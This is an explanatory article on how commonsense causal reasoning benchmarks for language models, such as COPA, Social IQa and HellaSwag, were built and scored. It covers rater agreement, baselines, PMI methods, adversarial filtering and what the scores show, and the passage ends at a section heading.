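# Benchmarks for implicit causal and commonsense reasoning in language models: how they are built and what their scores show

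## What it means to infer an unstated cause

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. One family of benchmarks tests whether a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can supply a cause or an effect that a text leaves out. The best known is COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (Roemmele, Bejan and Gordon, 2011). *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sorts 37 such benchmarks and related datasets. People often take a high score on one of these tests as evidence that a model knows how everyday events are connected. How well a score supports that conclusion depends on a few distinctions, and a single COPA question can illustrate most of them.

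Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the benchmark's official page, gives the premise that a man broke his toe and offers two possible causes. Either he got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot. People readily choose the hammer, yet nothing in the three sentences connects hammers with fractures. The reader has to know that hammers are heavy, that dropped things fall, that toes are part of the foot and contain bones, and that a heavy object landing on a small bone may break it. The reader also has to know that a hole in a sock exerts no force on the toe inside. A system that relied only on which words appear together might well choose the sock, since socks and toes are often mentioned together.

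### Implicit relations and the knowledge behind them

An implicit causal relation is a cause-effect link that the reader must infer because no word such as "because" marks it. For *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse*, Ding, Ping and colleagues (2025) trained the people who labelled their Reddit posts to distinguish implicit from explicit causality. Explicit causality has a marker such as "therefore" or "as a result". When causality is implicit, the reader infers it from context, the meaning of verbs or the order of events. In an example from the survey by Cui and colleagues, Tom got caught in heavy rain yesterday and worked with a fever today. Adding "so" between the two events would make the same relation explicit.

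The survey describes the boundary between explicit and implicit causality as unclear, and lists "prevent" and "stop" among verbs that indicate causation. One of Ding and colleagues' examples of implicit causality is that long isolation at home "eliminates cross-contamination", though the verb arguably acts as a causal marker. When people checked the labels that the model GPT-4o had proposed for 8,800 posts, they found it right about whether a post was causal 90% of the time, but right about whether the causality was explicit or implicit only 70% of the time. COPA is a slightly odd fit here, because its question already indicates that there is a cause to find, and the reader only has to work out which alternative it is.

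The toe question calls on commonsense knowledge, meaning what nearly everyone is assumed to know about everyday events. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) illustrates this with another COPA item, in which bananas ripen and the reader must decide whether people then squeezed them or ate them. The answer depends on the link between ripeness and being good to eat. Commonsense knowledge is part of world knowledge, the wider stock of facts about things, people and events. *HeadlineCause* (Gusev and Tikhonov, 2021), a dataset of paired news headlines, has an example that draws on this wider knowledge. One headline reports that Oklahoma spent $2 million on a malaria drug, and the other that Governor Kevin Stitt defends a $2 million purchase of such a drug. Readers who know that Stitt governs Oklahoma will see the connection at once, but others can still guess it from the repeated sum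 and so answer correctly without the relevant knowledge.

Common sense also varies with place and date. The survey mentions the thumbs-up gesture, which is friendly in one culture and rude in another, and the once-true claim that people who need light use candles. The right answer to a question about everyday causes therefore depends on a population of readers, which is usually unnamed.

### Necessary, sufficient and defeasible causes

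Two tests for causation recur in this literature. A is a necessary cause of B if B would not have happened without A, and a sufficient cause if A is enough to bring about B on its own. In general, dropping a hammer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a broken toe, since people also break toes on door frames and kerbs, and many dropped hammers leave only a bruise. On a single occasion, though, it can pass the test for necessity, because if this man had not dropped this hammer, his toe would presumably not have broken.

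Gusev and Tikhonov gave their paid online workers a single-occasion rule of this kind, under which the first headline causes the second if the second is impossible without the first. They preferred it to a sufficiency rule partly because it was easy enough for the workers to apply. But the rule counts too many things as causes, since the man's toe would not have broken if he had never been born, and nobody would accept his birth as an answer. It also misses some real causes. If a second hammer had been falling just behind the first, the toe would have broken anyway, so under the rule the first hammer would not be a cause. Ikuta, Styler and colleagues (2014) also report difficulties with this kind of definition in *Challenges of Adding Causation to Richer Event Descriptions*, and propose guidelines that instead treat causation as an intrinsic relation between the two events.

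Most everyday causes are partial. The survey's example is a pedestrian who crosses at a red light in front of a speeding car, where neither the crossing nor the speed alone would have caused the accident. Hobbs (2023), in a paper that dates from 2005, uses the term "causal complex" for the complete set of events and conditions that an effect requires. For the toe, this would include the weight of the hammer, the height of the drop, the position of the foot and the lack of a sturdy boot. Because nobody ever has the complete list, Hobbs reserves the word "cause" for a looser notion used for planning and understanding language. He describes this notion as nonmonotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some facts may no longer follow once more facts are known.

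Philosophers call an inference of this kind defeasible. Add to the story that the man was wearing steel-capped boots, and the hammer becomes a poor explanation, although everything already said about it remains true. Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, turn the idea into something measurable. They write CS(C → E) for the strength, between 0 and 1, with which a cause C leads to an effect E. A supporter A is added information that raises the strength, and a defeater D is added information that lowers it:

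CS(C + D → E) < CS(C → E) < CS(C + A → E)

Suppose an earthquake leads to a country's economic decline. The high cost of rebuilding is a supporter, which strengthens the causal link, while enough aid later arriving from neighbouring countries is a defeater, which weakens it. When existing automatic measures of causal strength were tested on such additions, CEQ, which relies on how often words occur together, moved in the right direction for 83.1% of supporters but only 17.5% of defeaters. Apparently, adding a sentence on the same topic raised the estimate whether it strengthened or weakened the causal link.

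COPA asks for the more plausible alternative rather than a provable one because causal inferences are defeasible. In *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) discuss a man who loses his balance on a ladder and then either falls off it or climbs up it. They note that both outcomes are conceivable and that the premise entails neither. They contrast this with the older task of textual entailment, which is to decide whether one sentence necessitates the truth of another.

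The gold label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, is therefore a comparative judgement here. In the toe question, it marks the hammer as a more plausible cause than the sock, but does not show how likely the hammer is. If "He kicked a concrete step" replaced the sock, the hammer would no longer be the obvious answer, though it would be as likely a cause as before. So the difficulty of such a question depends largely on the wrong alternative, and on the skill of whoever wrote it.

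### Two formats and their baselines

Each COPA question gives a premise and two alternatives, and the system must pick one. Its score is its accuracy, the share of questions on which its pick matches the gold label. Two baselines help interpret that score. Chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 50% with two options. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy obtained by always giving the most frequent label. In COPA it is also close to 50%, because the position of the correct alternative is randomised. A guesser's score still varies by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, on a 500-question test, so about 95% of guessers would score between roughly 46% and 54%.

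The other common format is classification, in which the system labels the relation, if any, between two events. In the simpler version of HeadlineCause, the labels are that the first headline causes the second, that the second causes the first, or that there is no causality. Most test pairs carry the label "no causality" (421 of 542 in English and 782 of 957 in Russian), so a program that always gives this label scores 78% in English and 82% in Russian. These scores are a more useful baseline than the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three labels. A model with 85% accuracy in English would be 52 points above chance but only 7 above the program that always answers "no causality".

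For this reason, researchers who use the format often report an F1 score for each label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (of the pairs given the label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the pairs that should have the label, the share given it). The program that always answers "no causality" has an F1 of zero on both causal labels. The baseline can also differ within a single project. Always answering "not causal" would be right for 55% of the 1,320 posts that Ding and colleagues had experts label from scratch, and for 65% of the 8,800 that GPT-4o labelled first.

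Forced choice and classification can make the task easier in different ways. A forced-choice question reveals that a causal link exists, and the contrast between the alternatives helps the reader identify it. A classification question doesn't reveal whether a link exists, but a dataset that consists mostly of unrelated pairs contains many easy items.

### Measuring agreement between people

Somebody has to decide what the gold labels are, and researchers check the decision by having several people label the same items. The percentage of items on which they agree can mislead, for the reason that raw accuracy can: if nearly everything is "not causal", two people who label carelessly will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share expected by chance, it is

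κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose that two raters label 100 pairs of events, with these invented results:

| | Rater 2: causal | Rater 2: not causal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: causal | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Rater 1: not causal | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 15 + 70 = 85 of the 100 pairs, so p_o = 0.85. Rater 1 answers "causal" 20% of the time and rater 2 does 25% of the time. If their answers were independent, they would both answer "causal" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the pairs and both answer "not causal" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so p_e = 0.65. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. If each rater had used the two labels equally often, p_e would have been 0.50, and the same 85 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

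Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa allows any fixed number of ratings per item, and the raters may differ from item to item, as they do in crowdsourcing, where many paid online workers divide up the labelling. It averages the agreement over all pairs of ratings on an item and computes chance agreement from the pooled frequency of each label, because individual raters may have labelled too few items to estimate their own label frequencies. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle items with missing ratings, includes a correction for small samples, and can count some disagreements as worse than others, which matters when the labels form a scale. All three measures equal 0.57 for the table above, but they diverge when raters have very different labelling habits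 or the data have gaps.

All three measure consistency, and people can be consistently wrong. The figures also depend on which items the builders keep. If they discard every disputed pair, they will report high agreement on a test that contains only cases people agree on.

### From a score to a claim about capability

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general problem as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with further assumptions A. They borrow an image from the theory of educational testing and compare the inference to a bridge of several spans, where the conclusion may fail if one span does, even if the others hold. Four spans are worth checking in tests of unstated causes.

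The labels have to be right. If 3% of the gold labels in a two-option test are wrong, a perfect reasoner scores 97%. A model that scores 99% must have matched some of the wrong labels, which it cannot have done by reasoning well.

The items must also require the reasoning, so a superficial cue, a feature of the wording that predicts the gold label, should not be enough to answer them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters* and note that in commonsense reasoning it is hard to separate the ability to reason from what the model already knows. A model may fail the banana question because it lacks the fact about ripeness or because it cannot use the fact, and the wrong answer does not show which. For tests that need world knowledge but are not meant to measure it, they recommend testing the knowledge directly first and adjusting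 the scores. This would be hard to do for something as diffuse as what people know about toes.

A benchmark must also be independent of the model it tests. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data, breaks this requirement. Gordon offers both halves of COPA for download and relies on competitors to behave ethically, which was a reasonable safeguard when competitors chose their training texts by hand. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. But it is hard to diagnose from scores alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet by following its original method and found that models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but ranked in much the same order. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slight differences in how they had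 collected the images, not to years of tuning on the old test.

Finally, a benchmark's sample of items has to represent the wider ability it is meant to test. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% drew their items entirely from readily available data and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a thousand questions about hammers, ladders and bottles may not represent everyday causation well.

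Even a good sample doesn't settle which ability a benchmark measures. A capability is a construct, meaning that it can't be measured directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives two requirements for inferring one from test scores. Scores on tests of the same capability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should do so more closely than scores on unrelated tests (discriminant validity). If models' COPA scores correlated as strongly with their history trivia scores as with their scores on other causal tests, there would be no reason to attribute them to causal reasoning in particular. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that such correlations also need a theory of how reasoning relates to other capabilities and to the tests meant to detect it. For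 commonsense causal reasoning, that theory would have to explain how judging causes differs from knowing many facts about everyday objects.

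## 2011 to 2012: COPA and its thousand handwritten questions

Before COPA, most researchers who wanted to give computers common sense tried to write it down in formal logic. An expert would take some part of everyday life, such as the behaviour of liquids, and state what everyone knows about it as axioms from which a program could draw conclusions. Researchers then tested the axioms on a few standard puzzles. Gordon and colleagues, who organised the first competition built on COPA, said this work had progressed slowly because axioms that cover a wide range of everyday situations are very hard to write, and because the field had no shared measure for comparing systems from different laboratories.

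Meanwhile, some groups had begun to gather commonsense knowledge in bulk. One extracted millions of facts from the grammatical structure of English sentences, and another mined how-to articles on the web for knowledge about activities. Axioms and mined facts have so little in common that the practical way to compare them is to have both answer the same questions. The organisers wanted those questions to be in ordinary language, numerous enough to test a broad range of approaches, and limited to one aspect of common sense so that a single research group could hope to make headway.

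Roemmele, Bejan and Gordon presented COPA in March 2011 at a Stanford symposium on logical formalizations of commonsense reasoning, where it was unusual. The programme, archived online in Commonsense Reasoning's *Proceedings*, includes titles such as "Horn Belief Contraction" and "First-Order Extension of the FLP Semantics". The most similar paper is Hector Levesque's "The Winograd Schema Challenge", which also proposed a test in plain sentences, but one that requires a program to work out what a pronoun refers to.

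COPA's organisers justified asking about causes and effects by pointing to how people read. People who read that a man lost his balance on a ladder wonder how high up he was and whether he had been drinking, and these guesses help them work out why it happened and what came next. An ideal test would grade a system's own guesses, but that was too hard to automate, so each COPA question offers two ready-made guesses and the system must choose the more plausible one.

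### Writing the questions

An author who has to invent a thousand everyday events will probably return to the same few subjects, so COPA's developers took their topics from elsewhere. According to *UTDHLT* (Goodwin, Rink and colleagues, 2012), they picked topics at random from a collection of personal stories on weblogs and from the Library of Congress's Thesaurus for Graphic Materials, a list of more than 7,000 subject terms for indexing pictures. The thesaurus includes subjects that few bloggers would have raised, such as aardvarks, abacuses, abandoned mines and abdication.

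According to Roemmele and Gordon's *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024), the question's author then wrote two one-sentence events, one of which clearly caused the other. If the question asked for a result, the cause became the premise and the effect became the correct alternative. If it asked for a cause, the roles were reversed. For example, one COPA question gives the tipping of a bottle as the premise and asks what happened as a result, and the correct alternative is that liquid poured out. The author could instead have used the pouring liquid as the premise and asked for its cause. Half of the thousand questions ask for a cause and half for an effect.

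The author also had to write a wrong alternative, a step Roemmele and Gordon describe as particularly challenging. It should be related to the premise in subject or in time without being an obvious cause or effect of it. In the bottle question, the wrong alternative is that the liquid in the bottle froze, which liquids can do, but not because a bottle is tipped. In another question, the reader has to choose whether a man fell unconscious because an assailant struck him on the head or because an assailant took his wallet. Both events fit a robbery and may have happened seconds apart, but only the blow explains why he fell unconscious.

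If the wrong alternative had been that a senator gave a speech, a program that knew only which words tend to occur together would have answered correctly, and its score would not have measured causal reasoning. Goodwin and colleagues repeat COPA's stated aim of impeding "purely associative methods".

A closely related wrong alternative can make a question harder for people too. In one COPA question, a man closes his umbrella, and the possible causes are that he got out of the car or that he approached the building. The answer is presumably that he approached the building, but the reader has to assume that he was about to go in and that someone getting out of a car in the rain would open an umbrella.

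Roemmele and Gordon's own 2024 experiment gives some idea of how exacting the format is. They had eleven language models write COPA-style questions and had people judge 300 from each model. About 46% of the best model's questions passed, and 10% of the worst model's. One rejected question asked what happened after some people opened an envelope. The supposedly correct answer was that they found $1,000 and the wrong one was that they found nothing, but opening an envelope doesn't cause either more than the other. Another asked why a woman "was fired for showing up late", and the answer was that she had arrived late, which only repeats the premise.

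### Checking the answers

Two people answered each of COPA's thousand questions, and a question counted as valid if both chose the alternative that its writer had marked as correct. The two disagreed on 26 questions, and Gordon and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.965. They replaced the 26 with new questions on which both raters agreed.

This kappa is a little higher than the 26 disagreements suggest. The raters agreed on 974 of 1,000 questions, or 0.974. If both chose the first and second alternatives about equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.974 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.948, which is also very high. A chance agreement of 0.25 would give 0.965, but the organisers do not report the value they used.

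Replacing the disputed questions with clear ones makes the gold labels more trustworthy, because a system that misses a clear question has probably made a mistake rather than taken a reasonable minority view. However, the test cannot show how a system handles situations in which sensible people differ about a cause. The replacement also pushes the human score towards 100%, since it removes questions that people were known to get wrong. Gordon and colleagues put human performance at 99% without saying how they measured it. The original disagreements imply a similar figure. If one of the two raters was wrong on each of the 26 questions, the pair made 26 errors in 2,000 answers and were right 98.7% of the time.

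Replacing only 26 questions had little effect, though. A system that guessed on all 26 would have missed about 13 of them, out of 1,000 questions in total. The authors had already done most of the selecting by writing only pairs of events with a clear causal link. In ordinary text, the link is often much less clear.

Two raters are also a fairly coarse filter. If four in five readers would choose the author's answer to a doubtful question, the chance that both raters choose it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so nearly two thirds of such questions would pass on the first attempt. There is some evidence that a few ambiguous questions did pass. *Doing Good or Doing Right?* (2021) had people answer COPA's test questions again and reported their agreement as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.919. Because the two answers are used about equally often, this implies that two raters would disagree on roughly 4% of the questions,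 compared with 2.6% in the original check before any replacements. Some of that disagreement may come from carelessness rather than ambiguity.

Asking people for the right answer also doesn't show whether a program could find it another way, such as from cues in the wording of the alternatives. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) later tried to neutralise those cues.

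The COPA team shuffled the finished questions and split them into a development set of 500, for building and adjusting systems, and a test set of 500, for the final score. They also supplied a program that checks whether the difference between two systems' scores could be luck, using a method Gordon describes as approximate randomization. The program finds the gap between the two systems' scores on the same questions. It then swaps their results on randomly chosen questions, which should make no difference on average if the systems are equally good, and measures the gap again. After thousands of rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the gap was at least as large as the real one.

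Only the questions that exactly one system got right affect the result. Suppose system A alone was right on 40 questions and system B alone on 32. Randomly swapping the two systems' answers produces a gap of 8 or more in either direction about 41% of the time, so this gap is not enough to conclude that A is better.

### Choosing an answer by counting words

The first systems to do better than guessing on COPA relied on a statistic called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would if each were scattered through the text independently:

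PMI(x; y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities that each word appears in a window, a stretch of text of fixed length, and p(x, y) is the probability that both appear in the same window. PMI is zero when the words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often.

To answer a COPA question, the program computes the PMI of words in the premise with words in each alternative and picks the alternative with the higher total or average. The example below uses the premise words "tipped" and "bottle" from the bottle question. The alternatives share "liquid" and "bottle", so the choice depends on "froze" and "poured". The counts are invented, for a corpus of one million windows, and logarithms are base 2.

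| Word pair | Windows with first word | Windows with second word | Expected together | Found together | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottle, poured | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 40 | 4.32 |
| tipped, poured | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.00 |
| bottle, froze | 2,000 | 800 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.32 |
| tipped, froze | 500 | 800 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.32 |

In the first row, the two words would appear together by chance in 0.002 × 0.001 of the windows, or 2 in a million. They actually appear together in 40 in a million, 20 times as many, so their PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 20, or 4.32. The average PMI is 3.66 for "poured" and 1.32 for "froze", so the program correctly chooses the liquid pouring out.

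The same procedure can easily go wrong on the toe question. Suppose "toe" occurs in 1,000 windows, "sock" in 500 and "hammer" in 400, and "toe" shares 20 windows with "sock" and 2 with "hammer". The PMI is 5.32 for the sock and 2.32 for the hammer, so the program selects the hole in the sock as the cause of the man's broken toe.

PMI is also symmetric, since swapping x and y leaves the formula unchanged. A program that uses it in this way therefore gives the same answer whether the question asks for a cause or a result. Goodwin and colleagues describe a surfer who has caught a wave and ask which is more likely to follow, riding to shore or paddling out to sea. A person would choose riding to shore, but would choose paddling out if asked what came before.

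### The SemEval-2012 competition

COPA became Task 7 of SemEval-2012, a workshop where research teams compare their systems on the same problems. The organisers supplied only the 500 development questions for training, too few to teach a system about the world, and encouraged teams to use any text or knowledge base they could find. Several groups registered, but only Goodwin and colleagues, from the University of Texas at Dallas, submitted results in the two-week evaluation period. They entered two systems.

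Their first system used PMI on pairs of words, counted in 8.4 million news documents with a window of 100 words. One development question says that a girl wanted to wear earrings and asks whether she got her ears pierced or got a tattoo. The strongest association for the correct alternative was −10.9, between "wear earrings" and "pierced ears", and the strongest for the tattoo was −12.8, so the system answered correctly. The values are negative partly because the system's loose matching of word pairs lowers the estimate of p(x, y). The team accepted this because only the order of the values matters. They also assigned a PMI of zero to any pair that never occurred together. Taken literally, this rule would rank such a pair above every pair in the earrings example.

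The second system added three more measures and learned how to combine them from the development questions. One counted how often the news text linked words from the two sentences through any of 24 handwritten grammatical patterns, such as one thing "causes" or "brought on" another. For a man who won the lottery, the patterns linked "won" to "rich" 15 times and to "owed" 5 times, which favoured the correct answer, that he became rich. Another measure compared the words' positive and negative associations, so a woman becoming famous would fit better with photographers following her than with her family avoiding her.

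The remaining measure was a PMI for events that follow each other in time, and the team's own example shows a weakness in it. The system had to decide whether a dog barked because a cat lounged on the couch or because a knock sounded at the door. It summed the values for each alternative and correctly chose the knock, by 11.05 to 5.60. But the knock alternative has two event words, "knock" and "sounded", while the cat alternative has only "lounged". "Knock" alone scored 5.78, barely more than "lounged", so the system would have favoured the longer description almost regardless of what it described.

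Gordon and colleagues compared the two entries with three earlier PMI systems. One counted words in the English books of Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The other two came from *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories* (2011), in which Gordon, Bejan and Sagae tried several ways of extracting causal information from weblog stories and found that simple PMI worked best.

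| System | Text it counted | Window | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, Project Gutenberg | 16 GB of books | 5 words | 294 | 58.8% |
| SemEval entry, PMI on word pairs | 8.4 million news documents | 100 words | 309 | 61.8% |
| SemEval entry, four measures combined | the same news text | various | 317 | 63.4% |
| PMI, about one million weblog stories | 1.9 GB | 25 words | 326 | 65.2% |
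| PMI, 10.4 million weblog stories | 37 GB | 25 words | 327 | 65.4% |

All of these scores are well above chance. The lowest, 58.8%, is almost four standard deviations above the score expected from guessing. The differences between the systems are less certain. Goodwin and colleagues' system answered 8 more questions correctly when they added three measures to PMI, but the p-value was 0.411. They thought the main obstacle was deciding which measure to trust on a given question, which seems to require some understanding of the question. The weblog systems' lead over the two SemEval entries was not statistically significant either.

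The kind of text seems to have mattered more than the amount. One million stories gave a higher score than Project Gutenberg's books, a corpus about eight times the size, and ten times as many stories answered only one more question. The organisers attributed the gain over Project Gutenberg entirely to the relationship between COPA's questions and what people write about in personal weblogs, and they considered news articles a step further away. Some of that closeness came from the way COPA was made. Its developers wrote new sentences, so the system couldn't simply look up the answers, but they took some of their topics from a collection of weblog stories that came from the same work by Gordon and Swanson as the one-million-story corpus.

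### What the organisers made of the scores

Gordon and colleagues found the results "somewhat discouraging". After more than a year, the best systems were still much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 99% they reported for people. They were certain that simple statistics about nearby words were not enough, and they doubted that large collections of text could readily supply the information COPA requires. They doubted that even a system that could find every causal relationship in an enormous collection of stories, and match it to the questions by similarity of meaning, would perform as well as people.

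They suggested that a successful system would have to treat each premise as a new situation and work out a range of possible causes and effects. To do this, it would need a knowledge base with broad coverage of everyday matters and enough inferential power to generate explanations like those logic-based systems produced. In effect, they were asking for a system that combined the breadth of mined knowledge with the reasoning of the older handwritten theories.

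Five systems that counted nearby words in four collections of text all scored between 58.8% and 65.4%, which is good evidence that this method isn't enough. The scores are much weaker evidence about what text contains, because counting how often two words appear near each other discards nearly everything the sentences say about them. Such a crude method would score badly even if the text held everything a reader needs to know about bottles and hammers.

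Later systems that were more selective about what they counted did somewhat better. *Commonsense reasoning using path analysis on semantic networks* (Mtarji, 2019) describes CausalNet, a network that links two words when they occur on either side of a phrase such as "leads to" or "caused by". Its creators reached 70.2% on COPA's test set, and a later system that also treated some multi-word expressions as single units reached 71.2%. Unlike PMI, CausalNet gives each link a direction, though not always the one a person would expect. It has "winter" causing "ice" 468 times and the reverse 812 times.

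The doubt about text itself did not last, because language models trained on text later answered nearly all of COPA's questions correctly, as Roemmele and Gordon acknowledged in 2024.

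## 2017 to 2019: crowd-written questions and pretrained models

By 2017, systems that answered COPA's questions by counting words had reached about 71%. The next gains came from BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia, and to judge whether one sentence could plausibly follow another. Researchers call this stage pretraining because it comes before training on a particular task. They then fine-tune the network by training it further on labelled examples of the task.

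COPA had only 500 questions for training pretrained models, and *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) and *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) both describe it as too small for them. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports how many examples BERT needed on SWAG, a test in which the model chooses what happens next in a video. With 64 training questions, the large version of BERT did better than the best model built on ELMo, an earlier pretrained network, had done with all 73,000. It needed about 16,000 to come near human accuracy, more than a small team of experts was likely to write by hand. Test builders therefore turned to crowdsourcing, which cost 33 cents a question for CommonsenseQA. They mostly used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

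### Writing and checking questions by the thousand

People asked to write wrong answers tend to leave superficial cues, such as favourite words or a typical length. Talmor and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking most of the answers from ConceptNet, a database of 32 million simple facts, like that a gambler can lose money. Their program picked a concept, for example "river", and three others with the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A worker then wrote a question for each of the three, to which the other two were wrong answers. The question for "waterfall" asks where on a river a person can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Bridges and valleys are also associated with rivers, so knowing which words go with "river" isn't enough to answer it. The worker also added two more wrong answers to each question, one chosen from ConceptNet and one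 invented, making five options.

Much of the difficulty came from the choice of wrong answers. BERT-large scored 55.9% on the finished test, but 92.3% when Talmor and colleagues replaced the hard wrong answers with random ConceptNet entries.

Two other workers checked each CommonsenseQA question, and the team kept it if at least one of them picked the intended answer. COPA's developers had required both to pick it. If only half of all readers would choose the intended answer, the question passes 75% of the time under CommonsenseQA's rule and 25% of the time under COPA's. Of CommonsenseQA's 122 writers, 10 produced more than 85% of the questions. Most of the questions don't test causal knowledge. In a sample of 100, 23 required knowledge of cause and effect, and 41 required knowledge of which things are found near each other.

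Social IQa is closer to COPA in subject. Its 37,588 questions ask why people did something, what they will do next or how they will feel. Sap and colleagues started from ATOMIC, a collection of 24,000 short events with their likely causes and effects. Workers turned an event into a small story, such as Alex spilling food all over the floor, and wrote right and wrong answers to a question about it. Other workers unknowingly supplied more wrong answers by correctly answering a different question about the same story, so these answers have the tone of right ones. For example, "get ready to eat" is a sensible answer to what Alex needed to do beforehand, but a wrong answer to what Alex will want to do next.

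Three workers then answered each question, and five more answered those in the development and test sets. The majority answer became the gold label, and the team dropped questions without a majority. This rule keeps questions on which a sizeable minority disagreed, and people scored 84.4% on the final set, far below the 99% human score that COPA's organisers reported.

BERT-large scored 64.5%, and some of its errors involved the order of events. In one question, Remy gives a hotel concierge her account so that she can check in, and the model predicted that she would next want to arrive at a hotel. Methods that count how often words appear together, without regard to their order, make the same kind of mistake.

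### Adversarial filtering

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, stopped asking people for wrong answers and had a language model write them. Each question gives a video caption and the first words of the next one, and the right answer is how that caption really ended. To remove wrong endings that are easy to spot, the team used a loop they call adversarial filtering:

1. A language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and the program assigns nine of them to it.
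2. The program splits the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. A classifier trains on the 80% to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. On the other 20%, the program looks for wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. It replaces two of these in each question with unused endings that the classifier rates higher.
5. The loop starts again with a new split and a newly trained classifier, until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

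Suppose the classifier rates a real ending at 0.7 and two of its wrong endings at 0.9 and 0.2. The 0.9 ending stays because it already fools the classifier. The 0.2 ending is removed, and an unused one rated 0.8 might take its place. Over many rounds, the classifier's accuracy on SWAG fell from about 60% to close to chance.

The loop can't distinguish a subtle wrong ending from a reasonable one, so people have to check the remaining endings. Each worker saw the real ending among five machine-written ones and picked the best two, which included the real ending 73.7% of the time. After 1,000 questions, the team judged agreement between workers high enough to use a single worker for each of the other 112,000, although Krippendorff's alpha for these rankings was only 0.43.

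SWAG's classifier combined four small models that used stylistic features such as sentence length and common words, so a machine-written ending could pass it and still be detectable by other models. BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG, against 88% for people. When Zellers and colleagues gave BERT only the four endings, without the opening caption, it still scored 74.8%. The machine-written endings evidently differed from the human ones in ways that the small models did not detect.

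HellaSwag used GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to write the wrong endings and BERT-large to filter them, replacing the models used for SWAG. With endings from SWAG's older language model, BERT-large's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however long the filtering loop ran, but with GPT's endings it fell below 30%. HellaSwag also added passages from the how-to website WikiHow, where one wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. BERT-large's accuracy settled at about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, since a longer text gives the model that writes it more chances to make a detectable mistake.

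At first, people chose the right ending for only 60% of the video captions. Over several rounds, the team replaced machine-written endings that workers found realistic, then kept the 25,000 video questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions on which workers did best. This selection and the filter, which had chosen endings that BERT-large got wrong, partly explain the wide gap between human and model scores in HellaSwag's row below.

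| Test | Questions | Options | Chance level | BERT-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | 5 | 20% | 55.9% | 88.9% |
| Social IQa | 37,588 | 3 | 33.3% | 64.5% | 84.4% |
| HellaSwag | 70,000 | 4 | 25% | 47.3% | 95.6% |

Models that had no part in the filtering did worse than BERT-large, so selection doesn't fully explain the low scores. The best ELMo-based model fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag. But the score does depend on which model did the filtering. When the smaller BERT-base filtered the WikiHow questions, BERT-large scored 63% on them, compared with about 41% when BERT-large was the filter. A low score on such a test is at least as much evidence that the model resembles the filter, or is weaker than it, as that the model lacks common sense. Zellers and colleagues accepted this and proposed that builders use the latest models to make a new version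 whenever the old one is solved.

The human scores for CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag come from majority votes of five people, so a mistake by one or two of them doesn't lower the score. If each person were right 80% of the time and they erred independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

All three teams also estimated how far the models of the day were from human accuracy. Talmor and colleagues expected BERT-large to reach about 75% on CommonsenseQA with 100,000 training questions. Sap and colleagues thought it would need nearly a million to pass 80% on Social IQa. Zellers and colleagues calculated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of pretraining on one GPU, unless algorithms improved. These estimates apply only to that generation of models. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024),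 Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Yi 34B scored 87% on a sample of Social IQa with ten worked examples in its prompt, though the study also cast doubt on some of the gold labels.

### COPA in SuperGLUE

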